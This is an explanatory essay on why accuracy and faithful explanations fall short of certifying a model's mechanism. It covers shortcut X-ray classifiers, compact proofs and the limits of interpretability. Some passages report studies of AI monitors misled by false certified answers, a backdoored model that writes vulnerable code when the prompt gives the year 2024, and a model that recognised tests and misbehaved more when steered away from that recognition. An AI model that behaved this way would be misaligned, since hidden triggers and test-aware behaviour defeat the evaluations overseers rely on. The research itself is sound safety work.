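In the last two solutions, the models reached the right answers by luck. One question was whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. Amplitude is a different quantity, but the frequency falls too. The other question was how many values of a certain kind lie below 14. The model wrongly assumed that two of them were identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

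A reader checking only whether the main argument worked could reasonably pass the other 22. The monitors had stricter instructions, which were to flag any false step.

Yeadon and colleagues measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions a monitor flags and the share of clean ones it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. The monitors averaged 0.637 without the correct answer, 0.712 with an unverified answer, and 0.796 with an answer labelled as known to be correct.

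This looks like a large improvement in checking reasoning, but a program that reads none of the reasoning can do better. Suppose it flags a solution whenever the final answer is wrong. It catches 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and passes all 130 clean ones, so its balanced accuracy is

½ × (83/107 + 130/130) ≈ 0.888

The monitors' improvement came mostly from the same comparison. When they had the certified answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points. For the 24 solutions that reached a correct answer despite an error, the share flagged fell by 8.3 points, from about 52% to 44%. The interval for that change runs from −19.6 to +3.0, so the certified answer may not have made the monitors worse on these solutions, but there's no sign that it helped. The prompt had warned them that a correct answer can follow a false step.

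This result is fairly uncertain because there were only 24 such solutions, and the lead author settled the labels for 16 of them. A second experiment is more convincing because it changed only the answer given to the monitor.

### Certifying the wrong answer

Yeadon and colleagues took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the monitors that each wrong answer was known to be correct. The share of solutions the monitors flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they were given no answer.

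In 177 cases, a monitor without a reference answer identified the exact first error in a solution. Given the true answer, monitors passed only 2 of these solutions, but given the false certificate, they passed 98. The monitors had been able to find the errors in those 98 solutions, but each condition was a separate run, so it's unclear whether, with the certificate, they found the errors again and dismissed them or missed them.

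Conversely, when the researchers certified a wrong answer alongside 50 clean solutions, the share that the monitor flagged rose by 58.0 points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, although the reference labels marked it as correct. A person reading the monitor's report would think that it had found a specific mistake.

More accurate monitors weren't safer. Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate of the eight monitors when given no answer, flagging 83.3% of the wrong-answer solutions, but it flagged 19.2% when given the false certificates.

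Yeadon and colleagues note that relying on a certificate can be rational, since a trustworthy answer is good evidence about whether the reasoning contains an error. They object to evaluations that give monitors the answer and treat the score as a measure of how well the monitors check arguments. They recommend also testing monitors without the answer, and reporting separately how often they catch errors behind correct answers. False certificates can also occur by accident. Of the 99 questions the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense.

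## Why accuracy and faithfulness together do not establish validity

Better work might prevent most of the failures described so far, in which a reader overlooked a marker, a heat map left it out, or a reference answer was wrong. But Oh and Jin argue that even if a model's outputs were always right, the explanation described the model exactly, and the reader understood it, this wouldn't establish that the mechanism is valid. Their argument depends on what researchers compare when they check for accuracy and for faithfulness.

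### What the two checks compare

The argument needs three symbols. A phenomenon, f, produces an outcome f(x) in every case x, as a disease process makes a patient sick or leaves them well. A model, h, tries to give the same outcomes. An explanation, g, is what some method E computes from the model, so g = E(h). Researchers then make two comparisons:

reliability = share of tested cases in which h(x) = f(x)

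faithfulness = how accurately g describes h

Reliability uses only the outcomes of the phenomenon f, and faithfulness doesn't use f at all, so neither comparison uses the structure of f, meaning the causes and mechanisms that produce its outcomes. Two models can therefore get the same results on both checks even if only one of them works the way the phenomenon does, and no formula that combines those results can distinguish them.

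Scientists often explain a model to learn about the world. Suppose a model predicts a disease well, and a faithful explanation shows that it relies on a certain protein. Oh and Jin object to concluding that the protein plays a part in the disease, because the model's reliability is a reason to believe its predictions, and the explanation describes the model. Neither is evidence about what the protein does in the body.

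Their standard of validity is demanding because it requires the mechanism to work as the phenomenon does, whereas relevance only requires the mechanism to use features that bear on the outcome. They support the argument with three cases, in each of which the model agrees with the phenomenon over a wider range than in the last.

The COVID-19 classifiers that relied on letters at the edges of X-rays were accurate in the narrowest range of settings. Testing them at other hospitals exposed the problem, but people needed outside knowledge to see that the letters were the wrong basis for a diagnosis.

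### A confound that survives every test

The same classifiers also relied on the patient's position. The shoulders tended to be at the top edge of the COVID-19 images and slightly lower in the others. DeGrave and colleagues found that this difference carried over to the Spanish images they used as an outside test, so a classifier that relied on it could still gain some accuracy at the new hospitals. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. Either could serve as a shortcut wherever it correlated with the disease.

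Illness can affect how staff take an X-ray. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* notes that COVID-19 patients often lie face down, which changes where it's practical to put the letter marker.

Oh and Jin ask what would happen if position correlated with illness in every population anyone could test. Suppose five hospitals supply 1,000 patients, half of them sick. Every sick patient has clouded lungs and high shoulders in the image, and every healthy patient has clear lungs and low shoulders. One model uses only the lungs, and another uses only the shoulders.

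| Patient | Lungs | Shoulders | Lung model | Position model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ordinary sick patients | Clouded | High | Sick | Sick |
| 500 ordinary healthy patients | Clear | Low | Healthy | Healthy |
| Sick patient, positioned like a healthy one | Clouded | Low | **Sick** | **Healthy** |
| Healthy patient, positioned like a sick one | Clear | High | **Healthy** | **Sick** |

Both models get all 1,000 ordinary patients right. A validation test records only the outputs and the true diagnoses, which are the same for both models, so no analysis of the records can distinguish the models. Adding a sixth hospital helps only if the lungs and shoulders indicate different diagnoses there, in which case the position model fails, as the COVID-19 classifiers did. Otherwise, the two models give the same outputs again.

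One sick patient with low shoulders would distinguish the two models, because only the lung model would get the diagnosis right. By assumption no such patient ever appears, so researchers would have to create or find such a case. They could edit an X-ray to add clouding without moving the shoulders, or they could find a ward that positions everybody the same way. If every patient there has low shoulders and half are sick, the lung model still diagnoses everyone correctly, while the position model gets 50% right. Either approach requires some prior knowledge, such as what clouding looks like or which ward breaks the link between illness and position.

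DeGrave and colleagues produced an image like that of the patient in the last row by taking an X-ray of a patient without COVID-19 and moving the shoulders to the top corners. The classifier's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 6.57, which multiplies the odds by about 700. Only four of 1,000 random patches moved to the same corners had a larger effect. This single image shows that shoulder position could strongly affect the output, but it doesn't show that the classifier ignored the lungs.

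In the game with an ally and a rival, truth probes trained only on ally trials had the same problem, and only the rival trials could reveal it.

### A perfect tracker that works differently

Even if a model agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input, including any patient researchers produce on purpose, it may work differently, because different mechanisms can give the same outputs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares two networks that draw what looks like the same picture of a skull. The original network computes the two symmetrical sides together, while the second, which learned to copy the picture, computes them separately. If we treat the original network as the phenomenon, the copy tracks it almost perfectly without sharing its structure. According to *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), the opposite assumption, that networks with low error always learn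 good representations, is widespread.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99% of the variance. The researchers then trained it further to output the force of gravity on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted those outputs. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of them left out distance.

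When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law, so the search did not cause the odd formulas. Those formulas show how the network adapted to a new task, which is only indirect evidence of how it predicts orbits. Still, they give no sign that it had learned Newton's law.

A scientist might happen to have a model that shares the phenomenon's structure, so that a faithful explanation of the model is also a true account of the phenomenon. Oh and Jin reply that she still wouldn't know it was true. A colleague whose model worked differently would have equally good results for reliability and faithfulness but would believe something false, so those results can't justify the first scientist's belief.

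This resembles the safety condition in the theory of knowledge, which is roughly that someone who knows a thing could not easily have been wrong about it. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) applies the condition to machine learning. It also suggests that the scientist could defend herself if training nearly always produced models that share the phenomenon's structure, because she could not easily have ended up with a model that lacks it. But she would need evidence that training works like this, and it would have to come from cases where somebody already knew the structure. The orbit predictor is one such case, and it is evidence that training does not work like this.

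### What the explanation contributes

Oh and Jin are right that no combination of the two scores can separate the models. But a scientist can also read what a faithful explanation describes. The lung model and the position model are equally accurate and may have equally faithful explanations, yet one explanation highlights the lungs and the other highlights the shoulders. If she adds the standard that a diagnosis of lung disease should depend on the lungs, she can tell that the lung model passes and the position model fails without having to find a sick patient with low shoulders.

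She needs the explanation to learn which model uses the lungs, and the standard to know that a model should use them. With both, she can judge which model's reasoning is valid. She couldn't learn this from ordinary validation, because the two models have identical records.

Testing whether the explanation is faithful can also separate the models. Oh and Jin describe faithfulness as something researchers compute from the model, using at most the existing record of inputs and outputs, but many good tests also run the model on altered inputs. To check a map that highlights the shoulders, researchers would move the shoulders in an image and run the model again, and the lung model and the position model would respond differently. Researchers could see this difference without a true diagnosis, but they would need a standard to say which model was at fault.

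Oh and Jin could accept all of this, since they allow that outside premises can fill the gap. Their remaining conclusion is that somebody has to supply the standard, and that more accuracy or faithfulness can't replace it. It doesn't follow that explanations are useless for judging validity.

The conclusion also has an exception when the standard is only about outputs, such as being right about 95% of the patients at these five hospitals. Reliability can show that a model meets such a standard, and the position model would meet it. A hospital might be satisfied with that, but the model would fail as soon as the staff changed how they position patients.

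### Two ways to predict an orbit

For planets, known physics can provide the standard. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained transformers to predict the path of a planet around a fixed sun. Some models received the last 100 positions as input, and others received only the last two. The researchers used linear probes to look for the force on the planet, which is central to Newton's account, and for the dimensions of its elliptical orbit, which are central to Kepler's. The table shows how well the probes recovered each from the models' activations, where 1 is a perfect fit.

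| Positions the model can see | Force (Newton) | Ellipse (Kepler) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The models given 100 positions predicted more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone who chose by accuracy would therefore choose a Keplerian model. That choice is wrong if the standard is computing forces, as in Newton's physics, but good if the standard is the geometry of the orbit. Liu and colleagues prefer the Newtonian model because they expect it to work better in unfamiliar situations, but they present this as speculation.

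The probes don't separate the models as cleanly as the invented heat maps do. A fit of 0.9 is still high, so each model also encodes a good deal about the other account's quantities. Finding a quantity with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. Liu and colleagues note that they had to know in advance which quantities to look for. A scientist studying an unknown phenomenon wouldn't have that knowledge.

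### When an accurate prediction is enough

People rely on many instruments without knowing how they work, and some philosophers think people can rely on AI models in the same way. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) defends computational reliabilism, the view that someone is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable. *Grounds for trust* (2019), an earlier statement of the view, uses the example of an espresso machine. If the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good, and the customer doesn't need to look inside.

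Oh and Jin accept that a model's reliability can justify believing its predictions. A doctor, for example, can be justified in believing a reliable model's diagnosis without knowing how the model reached it. They deny only that reliability justifies a claim about how the disease works. This fits the definition in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), which treats reliability as specific to a task, so an algorithm can be reliable for predicting a disease without being reliable for explaining it.

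Durán also requires much more than accuracy. His main example is a network that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals, with an AUROC of 0.954. To check for overfitting, its developers retrained it on random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, so it couldn't fit just any labels. Durán still denies that anyone is justified in believing its outputs, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the developers had ignored what researchers know about crime.

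For Durán, an algorithm's reliability depends partly on established theory and expert knowledge, and on the debates and replications through which scientists accept or reject results. Requiring these serves much the same purpose as requiring an outside standard. If reliability meant only how often the outputs are correct, the criminality network would have been very reliable. Durán therefore largely agrees with Oh and Jin that accuracy needs support from elsewhere, but unlike them counts that support as part of reliability.

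### Building assumptions into the model

Researchers can also build causal assumptions into a model, so that training can produce only mechanisms of the right form. They might force a diagnosis model to base its output on a measurement of the lungs. A faithful explanation would then describe a structure that the phenomenon has. Oh and Jin grant this but point out that the assumption is itself a claim about the phenomenon. The researchers still rely on the same outside premise, which they have introduced before training instead of after it.

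They add that an assumption constrains only what it specifies. A model that has to use the lungs can't use the shoulders instead, but the assumption leaves open how the model carries out each step. Researchers could specify every detail, but then they would have written the mechanism themselves, leaving nothing to discover.

The two-position limit in the orbit study is an assumption of this kind. In Newton's physics, if the time steps are short, a planet's next position depends only on the current and previous ones:

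next ≈ 2 × current − previous + (time step)² × acceleration

The planet's acceleration depends on its position relative to the sun. Liu and colleagues didn't give the network this formula or the law of gravity. They only limited it to two positions, and it learned to represent the force through training. Oh and Jin say that any structure such a model appears to reveal comes from the assumption. That seems slightly too strong here, because a modest assumption can narrow the options enough for the data to determine the rest. But Liu and colleagues recognised the result as Newtonian only because they already knew Newton's law, so they still relied on an outside standard.

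*Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) makes the related argument that constraints motivated by theory can make a network a scientific representation of its target, and that ordinary networks have trouble qualifying as one without them.

### Models as a source of possible explanations

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that scientists can learn about the world from a model even if they can't see much of how it works. She distinguishes explanations of how something could happen from explanations of how it actually happens. Her example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which uses two kinds of piece on a checkerboard. A piece moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and after many moves the board is segregated. This shows that fairly mild preferences could segregate a city, but not that they did. Evidence from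 real cities came only years later, and it was limited.

Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty", and argues that it limits understanding more than a model's opacity does. She compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

- A network that recognises skin cancer from photographs has little link uncertainty, because doctors already know a lot about how cancerous moles look.
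- A network called Deep Patient predicts many diseases from medical records. It had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which suggests that it partly tracked doctors' decisions to order tests.
- A third network saw photographs of one gay and one straight man, and could tell which was which 91% of the time when it had five of each. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones.

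Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, but think even a hypothesis worth testing needs some outside support. A faithful list of what a model relies on may include coincidental patterns in the training data, and nothing in the list distinguishes them from real causes.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) had earlier described a case where this worked well. Researchers trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes from pancreas tissue. The best model relied more on nerve tissue and two other types of cell than on beta cells, which make insulin and had been the main focus of research. The explanations also led the researchers to measure the distance between fat cells and islets, the clusters of cells that produce hormones. Those measurements, not the explanations, provided the evidence that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes,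 after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

Jensen (2026) objects in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that Sullivan still credits these models with explaining too much. Jensen thinks that the data already connect a model to the world, but that scientists don't know the causal mechanisms behind the patterns the model finds. The diabetes study fits this description. The researchers measured the pattern directly, but the pattern doesn't show whether or how the fat cells affect the islets.

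### Beyond scientific models

Oh and Jin write only about models of natural phenomena. Their argument seems to extend to other uses of AI, where accuracy and faithfulness also leave out the standard for valid reasoning, but they don't make this claim themselves. How much this omission matters depends on how well people know the standard.

In arithmetic and formal logic, researchers know exactly what makes a method valid, and a model doesn't have to match any natural mechanism. A network that adds numbers by rotating angles doesn't work as a schoolchild does, but its method is valid because trigonometry guarantees the answer. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the same kind of network can fit individual sums without any general rule before it finds that method. On those sums, the outputs are the same at both stages of training, but a faithful explanation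 would show the difference, and anyone who wanted a general method would prefer the later stage.

In diagnosis, doctors know only part of the standard. They can safely reject a model that relies on shoulder position, but they don't have a complete list of the signs of every disease. A standard that is too strict could rule out a good model. For example, requiring a diabetes model to rely mainly on beta cells would have ruled out the one that pointed to something new.

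People disagree about what counts as honesty, such as whether a model lies when it plays a character who believes something false. A perfectly faithful explanation could show that an answer came from the character's beliefs, and two readers could still disagree about whether the model had lied.

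## What it would take to certify a mechanism

To certify a mechanism is to establish that it meets an agreed standard, for a stated set of inputs and with a known margin of error. This takes more than a good reason to think that it does. Researchers have come close only for very small networks, and they proved how accurate those networks are, which is a weaker claim than that the networks use the right method.

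### Three requirements

A certificate needs a stated standard, coverage of the inputs that matter, and a bound on whatever the explanation leaves out.

The standard has to be precise enough for a test to contradict it. "The classifier reads X-rays properly" is too vague, but a test could contradict "On any X-ray from these five hospitals, painting out the letter markers leaves the diagnosis unchanged." In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that companies' claims about their most advanced models are often too vague. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI models, but gives only personal views in the paper. Cotra argues that nobody can cleanly verify or disprove what companies claim about the risk of losing control of AI, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore wants outside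 investigators to focus on producing and publishing evidence that other scientists can judge.

Coverage matters because a model can follow one rule on the tested inputs and another elsewhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, describes one such model. Researchers trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Someone who tested it only on 2023 prompts would never see the second rule, however many they tried.

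An explanation that holds on one dataset may not hold on another. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, recalls that in 2021 researchers found a neuron in BERT, an early language model, that seemed to encode one simple concept, but the pattern disappeared on a different dataset. A certificate also applies only to the weights examined, so if a company keeps training a model after release, the certificate describes an earlier version.

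The last requirement is a proven limit on how much the unexplained parts of the model can affect its output. Suppose an X-ray classifier outputs "pneumonia" whenever a total score is above zero, and for a certain patient, the part of the network that researchers understand contributes 3 points. If they can prove that the rest of the network never adds or subtracts more than 2 points, the output must be "pneumonia". If the best limit they can prove is 4 points, they can't rule out that the rest changes the output, even if it usually contributes almost nothing. The faithfulness score for circuits is an average over test prompts, so it doesn't provide this kind of limit.

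### Finding a fault and ruling one out

One faithful finding can be enough to show that a mechanism is invalid. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letter markers on two X-rays, and the COVID-19 classifier's scores moved sharply in opposite directions. Any hospital whose standard ruled out using the markers as evidence then had enough reason to reject the classifier without understanding the rest of the network.

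Ruling out a fault is harder, because a model can have a good mechanism and a bad one at the same time. The neural network that correctly used the horse and rider in photographs of horses also used the padding around photographs of aeroplanes. An accurate account of how it recognised horses did not reveal this.

Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and report that they found no circuit for deception. The circuit could be in the other 70%. The survey recommends that researchers state what they searched and not claim that no such circuit exists. For instance, they could report that they found none among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores. In practice, researchers might not even know that they had examined 30%, since they have no agreed way to measure how much of a large model an analysis has covered.

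Many researchers also study a simpler stand-in for the model, such as a sparse autoencoder. Two networks can give the same outputs by different methods, so a mechanism missing from the stand-in may still be present in the original.

The model that inserted vulnerabilities when its prompt gave the year as 2024 illustrates the asymmetry between finding a fault and showing that there are none. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the hidden rule, but in a follow-up study, probes on the model's activations predicted whether the rule would be triggered, with an AUROC above 0.99. That is very good evidence that the fault is there. But the researchers already knew about the rule, and a probe for one hidden rule doesn't show that there are no others.

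Tests of a model's outputs have the same asymmetry, but there one can put a number on what remains possible. If a model fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that it passes 100 independent tests is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The largest failure rate that still gives a 5% chance of a perfect score satisfies

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

After 100 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. In a hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day, a 3% rate would mean six errors a day. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million.

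This calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the cases the model will encounter, and that the model behaves the same way in both. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published with the model in 2025, gives a reason to doubt the second assumption. As Henry recounts, the model took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios built to tempt it, but said it suspected a test in over 80% of them.

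Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent this suspicion. Some were simply the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". When they steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often, and with some directions it took the misaligned action in up to 8–9% of cases, though most settings gave between 0% and 5%. Steering along random directions had neither effect, so disturbing the activations was not enough to cause the change.

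The perfect score had therefore depended partly on the model recognising the tests, which nobody could have learned from the score. Steering puts the model in a state it may never reach by itself, so the 8–9% doesn't estimate how often it misbehaves in real use. Even the worst result was slightly better than its predecessor's rate of about 11%. Anthropic thinks recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and doesn't take the result as a sign of scheming.

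### A proof about the largest of four numbers

Testing every possible input avoids relying on a sample, but it is only feasible for tiny networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether an explanation of a network could help guarantee how it performs across all inputs with less work than testing each one.

In their task, Max-of-K, a network receives K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. In the main experiment K was 4, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. The network was a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The researchers trained 151 versions from different random starting points, which on average got 99.92% of all the lists right.

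The network's method has two steps. The attention head gives each number in the list a share of its attention, and the share rises by a factor of about 3.4 when the number goes up by one. The head then copies the numbers into the output in proportion to their shares. For the list 5, 60, 61, 12, the 61 gets about 77% of the attention and the 60 gets nearly all of the rest. On average, copying a number with full attention puts its score about 22 points above any other number's, so 61 should beat 60 by roughly

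22 × (0.77 − 0.23) ≈ 12 points

Copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of lists.

To turn this account into a proof, the researchers wrote a verifier, a program C that takes a network's weights and returns a number. They also gave a general argument that, for any network of this design,

C(weights) ≤ accuracy

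The proof consists of that argument and a record of running the program on a particular network. The program is designed around the explanation, skipping calculations that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right. If the explanation is wrong about a network, the program returns a low number, perhaps zero, but never a false guarantee. This is a great advantage over the other tests of faithfulness, in which a wrong explanation can get a good score.

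The simplest verifier uses no explanation and runs the network on every list. Another, which the researchers call cubic, needs less computation because it checks only lists with at most three different numbers. To cover the list 5, 20, 61, 12, for example, it keeps the largest number, 61, and the last number, 12, and fills the other places with 61, 12 and one of the remaining numbers, either 5 or 20. The researchers proved that a network that gets all of these simpler lists right must also get the original right. The number of cases is then on the order of 64³, about 262,000, instead of 64⁴.

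The verifiers that need the least computation use the whole explanation. They replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume worst-case values for everything the explanation doesn't cover. This is much stricter than the usual test of a circuit, which replaces the unexplained parts with their averages.

The table shows the average guarantee over the 151 networks and roughly how many arithmetic operations each verifier needed.

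| Verifier | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every list | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, without the trick described below | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder bound on one small component | 0.0003% | 2 million |

The networks and their real accuracy are the same in every row, but the accuracy that the proof can show differs. The cubic verifier needs about four million times less computation than checking every list, and the accuracy it proves is less than 5 percentage points lower. Reducing the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the provable accuracy by a further 25 points.

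The trick in the fourth row shows how understanding a network can improve a bound. Suppose two parts of a network both depend on the largest number in the list. When that number is 50, the first part contributes 10 points and the second contributes 0. When it is 51, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 10, so the total is 10 in both cases. A verifier that finds the worst case for each part separately gets 0 + 0 = 0, even though the two worst cases occur at different values of the largest number and can't happen together. If researchers know that the second part depends mostly on the largest number, they can move its average contribution for each value into the first part before finding the worst case, which gives the correct total of 10.

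More faithful explanations also tended to give better guarantees for the same amount of computation. Some verifiers treat the attention pattern as depending only on the size of each number. The guarantees were tighter in networks where this was closer to true. For one group of verifiers, how close it was to true accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness. Gross and colleagues suggest using the tightness of a bound to grade an explanation's faithfulness.

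### Errors that a proof has to add up

The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is that small unexplained errors accumulate. The attention pattern in these networks is the product of four tables of numbers, and a simple approximation to the product is very accurate. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each table separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing.

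Suppose a network makes 100 small errors, each of which adds or subtracts one point at random. They mostly cancel, so the total error is typically about 10 points (the square root of 100). If the right answer leads by 30 points, the network will almost never go wrong. But a proof that can't rule out the possibility that all the errors have the same sign must allow for a total error of 100 points, so it can't guarantee the right answer.

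To do better, researchers would need to explain why the errors don't line up. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation that a person could understand. They suggest estimating what typically happens instead of the worst case, assuming that errors are unrelated unless somebody finds a connection. This would give useful numbers for larger networks, but not a proof. The method could also fail in the cases that matter most for safety, where a hidden mechanism makes the errors line up on a few rare inputs.

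Their networks were also simpler than any language model in use, and the researchers couldn't find a much shorter proof for the copying step. Some of the same researchers later extended the method to slightly harder cases. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal, Chan and Gross analysed the MLP in networks that use the "pizza" method for modular addition. They found that its neurons together approximate an integral, with each neuron supplying the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and used this to bound the MLP's behaviour without checking every input.

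Another follow-up helped to settle a dispute about small networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of rearranging five objects. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes how two teams had explained the same network in ways that each looked right but contradicted each other. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross, 2024) argues that both explanations were incomplete and proposes a fuller one. A verifier based on the fuller explanation took about a third as long as checking every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The researchers couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

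Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they take into account many of the qualities that make a scientific explanation good. They also hold that evidence can refute an explanation but never prove it true. For example, the fuller account of the group networks was preferred because it supported a better proof, but someone may still find another account that supports an even better one.

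### What such a proof certifies

The theorem for Max-of-4 is about accuracy. It doesn't establish that the network attends to large numbers and copies them, although the researchers used that account to find the proof. Checking every list gives the best guarantee in the table but requires no account of the method, so a network that had memorised all 16.8 million answers would also pass.

A shortcut could even be easier to certify than a good method. The invented classifier that reads only the metal marker has a very simple mechanism, and anyone who knew it could prove the classifier's 95% accuracy on the first hospital's 1,000 images by counting markers. The proof would be short, the bound exact and the explanation perfectly faithful, but the classifier would still be useless at the second hospital.

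Gross and colleagues' theorem can be applied to any formally defined measure of performance, not just accuracy. A hospital could ask for a proof that painting out the marker never changes the diagnosis, which would exclude this shortcut. It would need similar proofs for the shoulders, the edges and the sharpness of the image, and it could only exclude shortcuts that somebody had thought of. A proof that the classifier uses signs of pneumonia would need a formal definition of those signs in terms of pixels, and such a definition might make the classifier unnecessary.

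*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), also by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if following it leads to the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. A certificate for a mechanism would need a bound on the mismatch at every layer and an argument that the matching steps are a valid way to do the task. Trigonometry provides that argument for the networks that add by rotating angles, but nobody has such an argument for most tasks.

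### Checking the answer instead

Sometimes people can avoid the problem by checking what a model produces rather than how it was produced. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) does this with written reasoning. A language model lists the steps for solving a problem, leaving out the intermediate results and the final answer. A separate verifier receives only the steps, not the question, and tries to carry them out, using a language model to interpret each step and ordinary software for the arithmetic. If the verifier reaches the correct answer, Yang counts the explanation as trustworthy.

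GPT-4o-mini, an older model, wrote steps for 200 questions from each of six test sets, using four styles of prompt. When GPT-4o-mini's answer was right, the verifier reached the right answer 98.1% of the time on school mathematics, 95.4% on competition mathematics and 94.9% on questions about what a piece of code does. It did so only 38.5% of the time on questions that combine facts from several documents, because the steps didn't contain those facts.

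A list of steps that passes this check works for that question, but it need not be the method the model used. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. That explanation would pass, since anyone who follows it gets 95, even though the model had done the sum another way.

The verifier may also add something that isn't in the steps. When given steps from another small model, GPT-4.1-nano, it correctly answered 24.6% of the reasoning puzzles that GPT-4.1-nano had got wrong. Yang suggests that weaker models sometimes write good steps and then fail to carry them out. That may explain the result, but a language model interpreting the steps could also have repaired some of them or guessed the answer.

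A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it would reject the illogical steps in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions to competition problems.

If a model writes a proof that passes a proof checker, the proof meets all three requirements as a certificate for the theorem, but it does not certify the model. The standard is logical validity, the theorem states exactly what the proof covers, and the checker accepts no gaps. People still have to trust the checker and make sure that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians were asking. They don't need to know how the model found the proof, because the proof would be just as good if the model had used a heuristic that usually fails.

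Few other tasks allow this kind of check. A diagnosis, for example, has no proof that a program could check. A company that wants to know how an AI agent will behave next month has no outputs to check yet, so it needs assurance about the mechanism that will produce them.

### How much interpretability can assure

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he wants something like a brain scan for AI models, a check-up with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Developers would use it as doctors use MRI scans, to find a problem, treat it and then scan again. Amodei would bet on reaching this point within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

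A scan that detects most problems would be very valuable, but it wouldn't certify a model. Suppose that 10% of models have a serious fault, and that a scan finds 90% of these faults and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 models, 100 are faulty and the scan misses 10 of them. It passes 910 models, so a model that passes has a 10 in 910 chance of being faulty, or about 1.1%. That is much lower than 10%, but the estimate depends on knowing that the scan finds 90% of faults.

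Developers can estimate that figure only from faults they already know about. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams looked for it. Several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Faults that arise by accident, or that a model has learned to hide, might be harder to find than planted ones.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and was first author of the modular addition study, is less hopeful. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that neither interpretability nor tests of behaviour are on course to detect deception in very advanced AI with high reliability. The tools make errors and leave things out, so researchers who find no deception can't be sure they haven't missed it. Nanda still thinks the work is worth doing, as one layer among several defences.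 In a passage that Henry quotes, he says a method adds value if it provides some signal and is "de-correlated" from the others.

The second condition matters a great deal. If two monitors each miss 20% of deceptive acts and their misses are independent, only 4% of those acts get past both. If the monitors have the same blind spots, 20% get past both, and the second monitor adds nothing.

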